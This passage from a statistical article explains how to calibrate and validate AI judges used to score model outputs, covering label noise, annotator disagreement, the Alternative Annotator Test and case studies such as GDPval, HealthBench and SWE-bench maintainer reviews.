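Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws typically lies above their average. For ten versions, κ is about 1.54. If σ is 5 points and half the variance is real, the winner will appear about 7.7 points above average, but only half that lead will be real.

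A team can even adopt a harmful change this way. If a change lowers the true rate by 2 points and the standard error of the measurement is also 2 points, the change will look like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, the measured gain will average 1 point. Retesting the chosen version on new items with new labels gives an unbiased estimate.

### Detecting a change

When scores fall, the team needs to know whether the system got worse or the judge changed. Li's method has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors, at regular intervals. The answers and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the anchors' scores must come from the judge.

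In Li's main test, the judge scored one of 200 anchors for every five new answers. The method detected the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and less frequent scoring, it detected the switch in only 7% of runs. After the change to stricter instructions, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chat answers and in all 120 on summaries, provided it waited up to 300 items for the anchor scores to confirm this.

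A team that checks frequently needs a statistical test designed for repeated use. Li found that repeating an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of the chat runs in which nothing had changed. The method uses a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%, however often the team checks.

Rescoring anchors can't show whether a new system's wrong answers are more persuasive, because the anchors are old answers. The judge would score them as before while giving the new system higher marks, so the check would miss the problem. To detect it, people have to label a fresh random sample of answers from each new model, and from each new period as users' questions change.

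The team can then compare the judge's error rates in the old and new samples. Suppose the team labels 200 answers from the system with persuasive mistakes. About 40 will be bad, and the judge will typically have passed 20 of those (50%), compared with 30 of the 100 bad answers in the old sample (30%). The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 38 points. With samples of this size, the team would fail to detect a change this large about four times in ten.

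Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the old error rates are safe to use. With 160 good answers in the new sample and 100 in the old one, the margin of error on a change in sensitivity is about 7.5 points. A fall of that size would make the corrected rate 10 points too low. The team should put both ends of the interval into Fiedler's error formula and see whether the resulting error would change its decision, rather than only checking whether the interval includes zero.

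A team with 200 fresh labels can estimate the pass rate without the old calibration. The new labels alone give an interval of plus or minus 5.5 points, and combining them with the judge's scores narrows it to about 5. The old error rates are mainly useful for a first estimate while the team waits for new labels.

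## When the human labels disagree or are wrong

All the methods so far treat the human label as correct, but people often disagree about how to label the same item. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer and another fails it.

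When one reviewer passes an answer that leaves out a deadline and another fails it, what a calibrated score means depends on why they disagree. The reviewer who passed it may not have noticed the omission, or the rubric may not say whether an answer has to mention deadlines. Both reviewers may also have noticed the omission but disagree about how much it matters.

| Why people disagree | What a calibrated score of 0.8 can mean | What helps |
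|---|---|---|
| Slips | An 80% chance that a careful check would approve the item | More labels per item, or a correction for the slips |
| An unclear rule | An 80% chance that a labeller would read the rule in a way that approves it | A clearer rule and new labels |
| Different values | 80% of a particular group of people approve | Many raters per item, and a decision about whose views count |

### Slips

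Suppose each of the invented team's labellers gives the wrong verdict on 10% of answers, independently of the judge's errors. "Good" now means that a careful check would approve the answer. The labellers approve 4,500 of the 5,000 good answers and 500 of the 5,000 bad ones. Of the answers they approve, the judge passes 4,050 good ones and 150 bad ones, so its sensitivity appears to be 4,200 / 5,000 = 0.84. By the same calculation, its specificity appears to be 0.64. Youden's J therefore appears to be 0.48 instead of 0.60. A perfect judge would appear to have a J of 0.80.

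The slips also pull calibrated probabilities towards 50%. Among answers the judge passes, 75% are good but labellers approve 70%; among those it fails, 12.5% are good but labellers approve 20%. Combining 200 labels with the judge's scores then gives the precision of about 263 labels alone, down from 320 without the slips.

The estimated pass rate is still right, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel when half the answers are good. If 80% were good, the labellers would approve only 74%, and collecting more labels would not remove the difference. Reusing an old calibration can cause a larger error, because mistakes in the labels make the judge's apparent error rates change with the share of good answers, even if its real ones don't. If the team measured 0.84 and 0.64 on the old system and applied them to a new one with a true rate of 80%, the Rogan-Gladen correction would give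 87.5%.

A majority vote of three labellers would be wrong on only 2.8% of answers, but 200 judgements would cover only 66 answers. At a true rate of 80%, the estimate would typically be off by 5.3 points, compared with 6.8 for single labels on 200 answers. At a true rate of 50%, labelling errors in the two directions cancel out, so single labels would do better, typically being off by 3.5 points compared with 6.2 for the majority vote.

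The team could instead correct the labellers' approval rate the way it corrects the judge's. With a 10% slip rate, an approval rate of 74% becomes (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 80%. To estimate the slip rate, the team can have two people label some of the same answers. If each slips independently on 10% of the answers, they will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them.

None of this works if the labellers and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose the labellers still err on 10% of answers, but only on answers that the judge also gets wrong. The judge then appears to have a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.80, so its J appears to be 0.80 when it is really 0.60. Labelling answers twice won't reveal the problem if both labellers believe the same convincing falsehood.

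### Unclear rules and different values

Suppose 2,000 of the team's 5,000 good answers leave out a deadline. The true pass rate is 50% under a lenient reading of the rubric and 30% under a strict one. If half the labellers follow each reading, their labels will average 40%, which matches neither rate. A different mix of labellers would also change the estimate.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that reducing several defensible ratings to one "gold" label can confound a judge's validation. In the invented example, a judge that consistently applied the strict reading would appear to make errors whenever a lenient labeller had rated the answer. More labels wouldn't help. The team has to decide whether a deadline is required, then relabel the affected answers.

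A clearer rule can't settle a disagreement about values, such as whether a customer-service bot should offer an immediate refund or try troubleshooting first. Tallam, who gives this example, argues that the organisation should make that choice instead of leaving it to a majority of hired labellers. If the organisation wants its score to reflect the range of opinion, the judge should predict what share of people would approve each answer, and the team has to specify which people.

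One label per item can't show whether people disagree about each answer or agree that some answers are good and others bad. Approval would average 50% if every answer divided opinion evenly, but also if everyone approved the same half of the answers and rejected the rest.

Published evaluations often don't report how much their human reviewers disagreed. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on long-form text generation. More than half did not report whether their reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

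### How many people should label each item

For an average approval rate, it is best to spread the judgements over as many items as possible. With N items and K independent labels on each,

variance = (variance of the items' approval shares) / N + (average variance between labellers) / (N × K)

If the total number of labels, N × K, is fixed, labelling fewer answers (N) more times each (K) increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. With a 10% slip rate, labelling 200 answers once gives an interval of plus or minus 6.9 points, while labelling 40 answers five times gives plus or minus 13.1 points.

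*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice for comparisons between two models. The researchers built a simulator and fitted it to five sets of real ratings. The simulator gives each item its own probability for each label, then draws human ratings and model A's answers from those probabilities. It draws model B's answers from the same probabilities mixed with noise. The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 annotations, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

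For a mixture with 30% noise, the table gives the smallest budget that produced a statistically significant difference and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget. "Majority vote" compares each model's most common answer with people's. "Spread of opinion" compares the full distributions of answers.

| What people rated | Majority vote: annotations | Majority vote: raters per item | Spread of opinion: annotations | Spread of opinion: raters per item |
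|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For majority votes, using many items with one or two raters each usually worked best. The exception had 12 categories, where one person's choice is probably a poor guide to the most common choice. Comparing the spread of opinion took many more raters per item but never more than 1,000 annotations in total. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual three to five raters are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

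The best allocations in the table should not be copied literally. A thousand annotations with 120 raters per item cover only eight items, and the allocation in the last row covers only one. So few items can be enough in the simulation because the same proportion of noise affects model B's answers to every item. A real system's faults may be concentrated in a few topics, which eight items could easily miss. The best allocation also depends on the statistic. For the spread of opinion, confidence intervals on these five datasets were narrowest with one to eight raters per item. The researchers have not tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

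Other studies also give different answers, depending on the aim, about how many ratings to collect per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also using simulation, found that as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison more reproducible for the same budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Raters have habits, such as general strictness, that affect all their labels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that allowing for these habits raises the budget needed for a significant result. For one measure of error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot-safety data.

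The hypothetical team wants a pass rate, so it should generally label 200 different answers once each, plus a few twice to measure disagreement. Two hundred judgements are too few to describe the spread of opinion well, because that takes more than ten raters per answer, which would leave fewer than 20 answers.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

If people disagree with each other, it seems unfair to expect a judge to agree with them perfectly. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with individual people instead. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

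1. Leave out one person. On each item, compare how well that person and the judge match everyone else's labels.
2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
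4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets ranging from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. Two of the six models could not process the images in two datasets, which left 56 combinations of model and dataset. With a basic prompt, 25 of the 56 passed. With better prompts, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets.

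The exception was MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The newer result doesn't refute that finding, because it came from only 120 comparisons and three experts, and a small sample makes a judge less likely to pass.

Results also varied within a dataset. All the models tested on skin lesions passed when judging colour features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry. A team that needs several kinds of judgement should therefore test each kind separately.

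### Does matching the others justify replacing a person?

The invented judge is wrong on 20% of answers, and the labellers are wrong on 10%. If three labellers took part in the test and all the errors were independent, the judge would match the other two at least as well as the left-out person on 85% of answers, and the person would do at least as well as the judge on 93%. The allowance for experts lowers the figure the judge has to beat from 93% to 73%. With 100 answers, the judge would typically pass, despite being wrong twice as often as the people it would replace. With the allowance for crowd workers, it would typically fail.

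A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough once its savings over human labelling are counted, and the researcher decides how much they count by choosing ε. Calderon and colleagues found that almost every model passed almost every test when ε was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. They advise researchers to justify their choice of ε and to report how well the human annotators agreed with each other.

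The test also compares the judge with one person at a time, but a team usually wants to replace all of its labellers. If the hypothetical judge replaced one of three labellers, the majority vote would approve about 52% of answers, close to the true rate of 50%. If it replaced all three, it would approve 60%, so a judge that passes the test can still need a bias correction.

The deeper problem is that the other people's labels are treated as the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a judge that always reproduces the majority vote gets the best possible score. If most labellers overlook missing deadlines, a judge that also overlooks them will score better than one that notices them. Skewed labels can also make a judge look better than it is. On one measure of summary quality, people gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, whose scores were similarly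 skewed, was the only model to pass, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight.

The test also needs each person to label many items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found the test's main result uninformative in a study where 288 people each rated only ten pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures the change in agreement. The model passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10%.

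Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations passed. Using each model's best prompt raised this to 95, though choosing the best of several results on the same data makes the models look better than they are. Newer models still fail on some datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 with at least one prompt, but no model passed on the other four.

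One dataset, of small photographs, had known answers, and people were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that agreement can be used in place of accuracy when people are usually right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that people and the model share. They also advise against using it when human agreement is very low, because even random labels sometimes passed in their simulations.

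When raters' values differ, it isn't enough for a model to match their shared opinion. On the chatbot-safety data, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of the 13 demographic groups they tested separately. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

### Labellers who see the judge's verdict

Showing people the judge's verdict and asking them to correct it might save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested a similar arrangement with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, people assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, with five people reading each excerpt. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's choices as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

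Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose only 40% of the themes GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. GPT-4's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly added themes, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers scored the same answers against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a list.

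The suggestions also changed the overall results. The number of excerpts labelled as showing people basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions made labellers more confident but no faster, although an extra question about the suggestions may have slowed them down.

Some of the suggestions may have been better than the labellers' own choices. The experiment had no independent standard for the themes, so its results can't show whether they were. Experts might also be less swayed by suggestions than crowd workers. But even if the suggestions improved the labels, the labels were no longer an independent check on GPT-4.

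Suppose the invented team's labellers were otherwise accurate, but seeing the judge's verdict made them accept half of its errors. They would pass 750 of the 1,500 items it wrongly passed and fail 250 of the 500 it wrongly failed. The judge's J would appear to be 0.79, and the corrected pass rate would be 55%, which still contains half of the bias the correction was meant to remove.

Labellers should work without seeing the judge's score, verdict or explanation. If the team samples by score, it should shuffle the items so that labellers can't guess the judge's verdict from the batch. People who review escalated items may need the judge's explanation to work quickly, but the team should keep their labels out of the calibration set.

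### When the judge is better than the labellers

A judge can be more accurate than the people available to check it, as some models were on the photographs. Treating every disagreement as the judge's error would then penalise it for being right. But comparing it with those people's labels can't show that it is more accurate. If the judge is wrong on 5% of answers and the labellers on 10%, and their errors are independent, they agree on 86% of answers, and they would agree just as often if the two error rates were swapped.

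A claim that the judge outperforms people needs a better standard than the labels in dispute. The team can check some outcomes directly, such as whether a booking exists. For others, it can ask experts or have a senior reviewer decide after seeing the evidence. Calderon and colleagues say that a test of whether a model outperforms people needs such gold labels and should set the cost allowance to zero. If only one expert is available, they suggest comparing how well the judge and non-experts each match that expert.

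For pass-or-fail verdicts, the team can save expert time by adjudicating only the disagreements, because answers on which the judge and the human label agree don't affect which is more accurate. With these error rates, 200 answers would produce about 28 disagreements, and the judge would be right on about 19. This is only weak evidence that the judge is more accurate, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The adjudicator shouldn't know which verdict came from the judge. To estimate how often each is wrong, the team also has to adjudicate a random sample of the answers on which they agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

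## How published evaluations have checked their automated graders

A team can keep labelling answers until it understands its own automated grader, but readers of its evaluation have only the published figures. Many papers give just one or two figures comparing the grader with people, such as an agreement rate. Whether readers can interpret a headline score depends on which figures the evaluators reported, whose answers people checked and how the evaluators chose those answers.

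### Matching averages in a Rwandan clinical study

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether language models could replace doctors in rating medical advice. Community health workers in Rwanda had submitted thousands of clinical questions, and five models and local clinicians had answered them. The researchers drew 524 questions at random and recruited two groups of three general practitioners. In each group, two doctors rated every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria and discussed any ratings more than a point apart, while the third supervised. Five automated judges rated the same answers.

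A judge counted as matching the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average rating was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 rated answers more harshly than the doctors on eight criteria and Gemini rated them more leniently on eight, so the same answers would have received quite different overall scores depending on the judge.

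Matching averages are weak evidence that judges and doctors agree on individual answers. The average kappa (a version that counts near misses as partial agreement) was 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, compared with 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two judges. The average rank correlation between judges and doctors was 0.24. If the ratings followed a bell curve, that would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37, and adding the judge's ratings to 200 human ratings would give only about as much precision as 230 human ratings.

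The margin of 0.2 points is also too wide for ranking the best models. The original study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), reported average human ratings in English of 4.56 for Gemini 2, 4.53 for GPT-4o and 4.49 for o3-mini. A judge could stay within 0.2 points of the doctors on every criterion and still reverse that order, unless its error was the same for all three models. The error might differ between models, because Claude's ratings rose much more steeply with an answer's length than the doctors' did.

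Combining the judges helped slightly. The best weighted jury matched the doctors on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the same doctors' ratings, so the gain may not carry over to new answers. A jury with equal weights matched them on only one.

No judge or jury matched the doctors on demographic bias. The judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the doctors saw bias in some of them. Subtracting the average difference between the judges' and doctors' scores would correct the average for these answers, but not for a later system that gave more biased advice, because the judges would still give it perfect scores. This criterion therefore needs human ratings every time.

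On the other criteria, a team could use the average differences to roughly correct scores for similar answers in the same language. Switching to Kinyarwanda increased MedGemma's average error by 0.24 points, more than the whole margin. The doctors' ratings are public, so another team can run its own judge on the same answers and measure that judge's errors directly.

The 75-to-1 price ratio in the earlier budget calculations compares this study's human ratings, at $9.17 each, with its most expensive judge. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that, even at a tenth of the human price, checking one question per health worker every working day would cost Rwanda over $13 million a year. That figure covers checking every answer, which is necessary only for catching individual bad ones. Rating a random sample of about 1,070 answers at the full price would cost about $9,800 and estimate the share of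 acceptable answers to within 3 percentage points.

### An agreement rate close to the experts' own

GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work, such as preparing a legal memo or a sales forecast. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from each occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without telling them which was which. Reviewing a deliverable took an average of 109 minutes. The researchers also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons for 220 published tasks.

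A win for the model counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and agreement was one minus the difference between two graders' scores. Average agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts. These figures leave out 12 tasks that the automated grader often couldn't handle, such as those requiring internet access.

The 5-point difference in agreement can understate how much less accurate the grader is than an expert, because both agreement rates also reflect the mistakes of the expert used as the reference. If there are no ties, each comparison has a right answer, and the grader and the experts all err independently and equally often in both directions, two experts who are each right about 82% of the time would agree 70.8% of the time. To agree with such an expert 65.7% of the time, the grader would have to be right about 74% of the time, an error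 rate of 26% compared with 18% for an expert.

The base rate matters here too, and it makes an agreement rate in the sixties unimpressive by itself. In the paper, GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons with human professionals, o4-mini 29.1%, o3 35.2% and GPT-5 39.0%. If ties were rare, a program that always preferred the human's work would agree with the experts about 71% of the time on these four models. The grader's 65.7% isn't directly comparable, because it also covers stronger models.

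The average disagreement of 34.3 points can't be used to correct the grader's win rate, because it doesn't show the direction of the errors. The win rate could be too high or too low by that much if every error went the same way, or exactly right if the errors cancelled out. The paper doesn't report the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which would settle this. Even with those figures, applying the same correction to every model would be risky, because the grader, itself an OpenAI model, agreed less well with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models.

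The headline results come from human experts, not the automated grader. The experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading. A score from the automated grader is much weaker evidence. Even if its errors were evenly balanced and models won half the time, adding its verdicts to 200 expert comparisons would give only about the precision of 220 expert comparisons.

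### One F1 score fits many different judges

HealthBench, another OpenAI test, uses a model to decide whether answers about health meet criteria written by physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the 60,896 physician verdicts that OpenAI released for checking its grader. The verdicts cover 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion, most reviewed by only two physicians. Physicians judged the criterion met 77.0% of the time, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

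The paper cites a macro-F1 of 0.709 for the grader, GPT-4.1. The F1 score for passes is the number of correct passes divided by the sum of correct passes and half of all errors. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails, so it gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. But it counts wrong passes and wrong fails together, so it can't show whether a judge is too generous or too strict. These three invented judges all have a macro-F1 of about 0.71 when the true rate is 77%.

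| Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.80 | 62% | −15 points |
| 0.87 | 0.55 | 77% | none |
| 0.96 | 0.40 | 88% | +11 points |

A second limitation is that the physicians' verdicts cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share. HealthBench also scores answers on criteria specific to one conversation, and the grader may be better or worse on those.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Supplying the missing details could therefore make the labels somewhat more consistent, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

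Reporting more summary figures doesn't necessarily show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, checked their automated grader against the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 verdicts. Its accuracy was 0.945, its kappa 0.861 and its macro-F1 0.930, all slightly better than the physicians' own averages. A reader can work out from these figures that about 71 verdicts were wrong and that roughly 27% of the criteria were met, but not which direction the errors went. The grader's raw rate of criteria met could be up to 5.5 points too high or too low, and the models in second and third place on this part of the benchmark were only 2.9 points apart.

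The sample was better designed than most, with three items drawn at random from each of 53 diseases. Because some diseases have more items than others, an overall error rate would need reweighting to represent the whole benchmark. More seriously, all the checked answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the benchmark ranks ten models. The physicians also did not check any answers to the standardised scenarios, which account for nearly half of the available points.

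The scoring rule makes correction harder still, because an answer earns no points if the grader finds any safety-critical error. A single false alarm can therefore reduce a good answer's score to zero. With two such checks per answer and a false-alarm rate of 2% on each, about 4% of safe answers would lose all their points. This loss would not show up in a corrected share of criteria met.

Precision and recall are more useful. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also pass, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Both count the same correct passes, so

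true rate = raw rate × precision / recall

For the invented team, this gives a true rate of 0.60 × 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.50. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked several automated judges, and each had precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96. Sampling error aside, the true rate is therefore between 0.95 and 1.04 times the raw rate. This range holds only for the population the clinician checked, because precision changes with the base rate.

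### Code that passes tests but would not be merged

Coding evaluations often use a set of tests as the grader. SWE-bench Verified gives AI agents 500 real problems from open-source software projects and runs tests on the code changes, or patches, that they submit. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked whether the people who maintain those projects would accept the patches. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed patches by five models for 95 problems, covering all 265 patches that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed.

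The maintainers accepted far fewer patches than the tests did. The average pass rate was 56%, and the merge rate was 34.9 points lower, which METR calculated by counting every failed patch as a rejection. When maintainers reviewed failed patches, they would have merged one for one of 27 problems, which suggests that the tests occasionally reject good work. If the same proportion applied to all 210 failed patches, the full results would be roughly as follows.

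| | Tests passed | Tests failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers would merge | 99 | 8 | 107 |
| Maintainers would not merge | 166 | 202 | 368 |
| Total | 265 | 210 | 475 |

These counts are enough to correct the automated score. The tests passed 99 of the 107 mergeable patches, a sensitivity of 0.93, and failed 202 of the other 368, a specificity of 0.55. An average score of 56% therefore corresponds to a merge rate of about 23%. The count of eight missed patches is the largest source of uncertainty, because one problem in 27 is consistent with a rate from about 1% to 18%. This uncertainty alone gives a merge rate between 21% and 29%. A larger sample should be used to check for wrong failures, since OpenAI has warned that tests taken from real code changes can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution.

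Maintainers are also imperfect judges. METR had them review 47 human-written patches that their projects had previously merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which raised the merge rate of 23% to about 33% and reduced the gap between tests and maintainers to 24.2 points. This is a Rogan-Gladen correction applied to people, with a sensitivity of 0.68 and an assumed specificity of 1. Given the uncertainty in the 68%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 28% to 42%, but METR's published intervals omit this uncertainty. If maintainers also accepted 5% of bad patches, the corrected rate would fall to 28%.

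The design probably made the gap look smaller than it is. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them more willing to accept the code, and asked them to ignore missing tests in the patches. But unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to respond to comments. METR says the result doesn't show a limit on what the agents could do.

The counts are not a safe basis for estimating a newer model's merge rate from its test score. Suppose a new model passed the tests on 80% of problems. If a passed patch were still as likely to be mergeable as before, the model's merge rate would be 31%. If the tests' sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, it would be 73%, above the 68% for human-written patches. METR found that code quality had improved between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the relationship between passing the tests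 and being mergeable was already changing. Only a new review could show where between 31% and 73% the new model's merge rate falls.

### When experts have graded every answer

Automated scores are easiest to correct when both people and the automated judge have graded every answer. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours on six models' answers to 413 questions about European business decisions. Two experts graded each answer on a five-point rubric and against a checklist written for that question. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not one of the six models, then graded every answer in the same two ways.

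| Model | Rubric: experts | Rubric: judge | Rubric: corrected | Checklist: experts | Checklist: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 4.22 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 3.93 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 3.78 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 3.40 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 3.20 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

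The judge ranked the six models correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. On the checklist, it increased Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 from 3.5 points to 9.9. The judge's checklist error averaged 6.5 points but ranged from less than 1 point for Fable 5 to more than 10 for Mistral Large, so adding the average to every model's score would not correct Fable 5's lead.

A straight-line correction does better on the rubric, reducing the average error from 0.23 to 0.07 points. The corrected column shows each model's human score as predicted by a line fitted to the other five models, so a model's own human score is never used to correct it. Six models are too few to be sure that the line would work for a seventh, but the result suggests that the judge's main error is in the scale of its scores, which is easy to correct.

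Arnal and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that the judge's rankings agreed better with an individual expert's (a Kendall correlation of 0.47 to 0.51) than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.34 to 0.43). They call this an artefact of the judge's more variable scores, but Kendall's correlation depends only on the order of the answers, so stretching the scores can't raise it. The gap is probably there because individual experts' rankings are very noisy. Arnal and colleagues are right that a high correlation doesn't make the judge's scores accurate.

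*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), in which models and medical specialists compared the same pairs of answers, also found exaggerated differences. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ranking had a correlation of −0.20 with the specialists', and rescaling scores can't correct the order of a ranking.

In EuroExec's headline result, experts judged that the best model, Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. The question writers had to revise each question until an automated grader found that Claude Haiku 4.5's answers met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. The 56.9% therefore applies to questions selected to be hard for a smaller model, and the same experts' everyday questions might give a much higher figure.

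### What a report should state

Fiedler ends the study of shared calibrations with a checklist for reporting judge-based results. Its main points are:

1. **The quantity estimated and the correction.** Say whether the score is the judge's raw rate or an estimate of what people would decide, and name the method used to correct it.
2. **One system or a comparison.** A calibration that is good enough for one system's score may not be good enough for the difference between two.
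3. **The calibration design.** Give the number of human labels and say whether they came from each system or from only one. Using one system's labels for another needs a justification.
4. **The intervals and what they cover.** The uncertainty may come from the choice of test items, the choice of labelled items or repeated runs of the judge. METR's note does this well when it says that its intervals exclude the uncertainty in the human baseline.
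5. **The judge's error rates for each system.** Report sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J with intervals, and for a comparison also the difference in J.
6. **A weaker claim when the judge is poor.** The same applies if J differs between systems.

The evaluations above suggest adding how the evaluators chose the labelled items and which they excluded, such as the 12 tasks GDPval's grader couldn't handle. They also suggest adding what the human graders knew and how often they disagreed, because METR's maintainers knew that the patches had passed and HealthBench's physicians often had no majority.

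For the invented team, a full statement would take only a few lines:

> We estimate that people would pass 50% of this system's answers (95% interval 44.5% to 55.5%). The judge passed 60% of 10,000 answers, and we corrected that rate with a tuned prediction-powered estimate, using 200 human labels on a random sample of the same answers. The interval covers the sampling of answers and labels, but not changes in the judge between runs or mistakes that all labellers share. The judge's sensitivity was 0.90 (± 0.06), its specificity was 0.70 (± 0.09) and its Youden's J was 0.60 (0.49 to 0.71).

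The team should also publish the four counts behind those rates, which in a typical sample would be 90 correct passes, 10 wrong fails, 70 correct fails and 30 wrong passes. Readers can use these counts to calculate accuracy, kappa, F1 or a likelihood ratio, or to apply a different correction.
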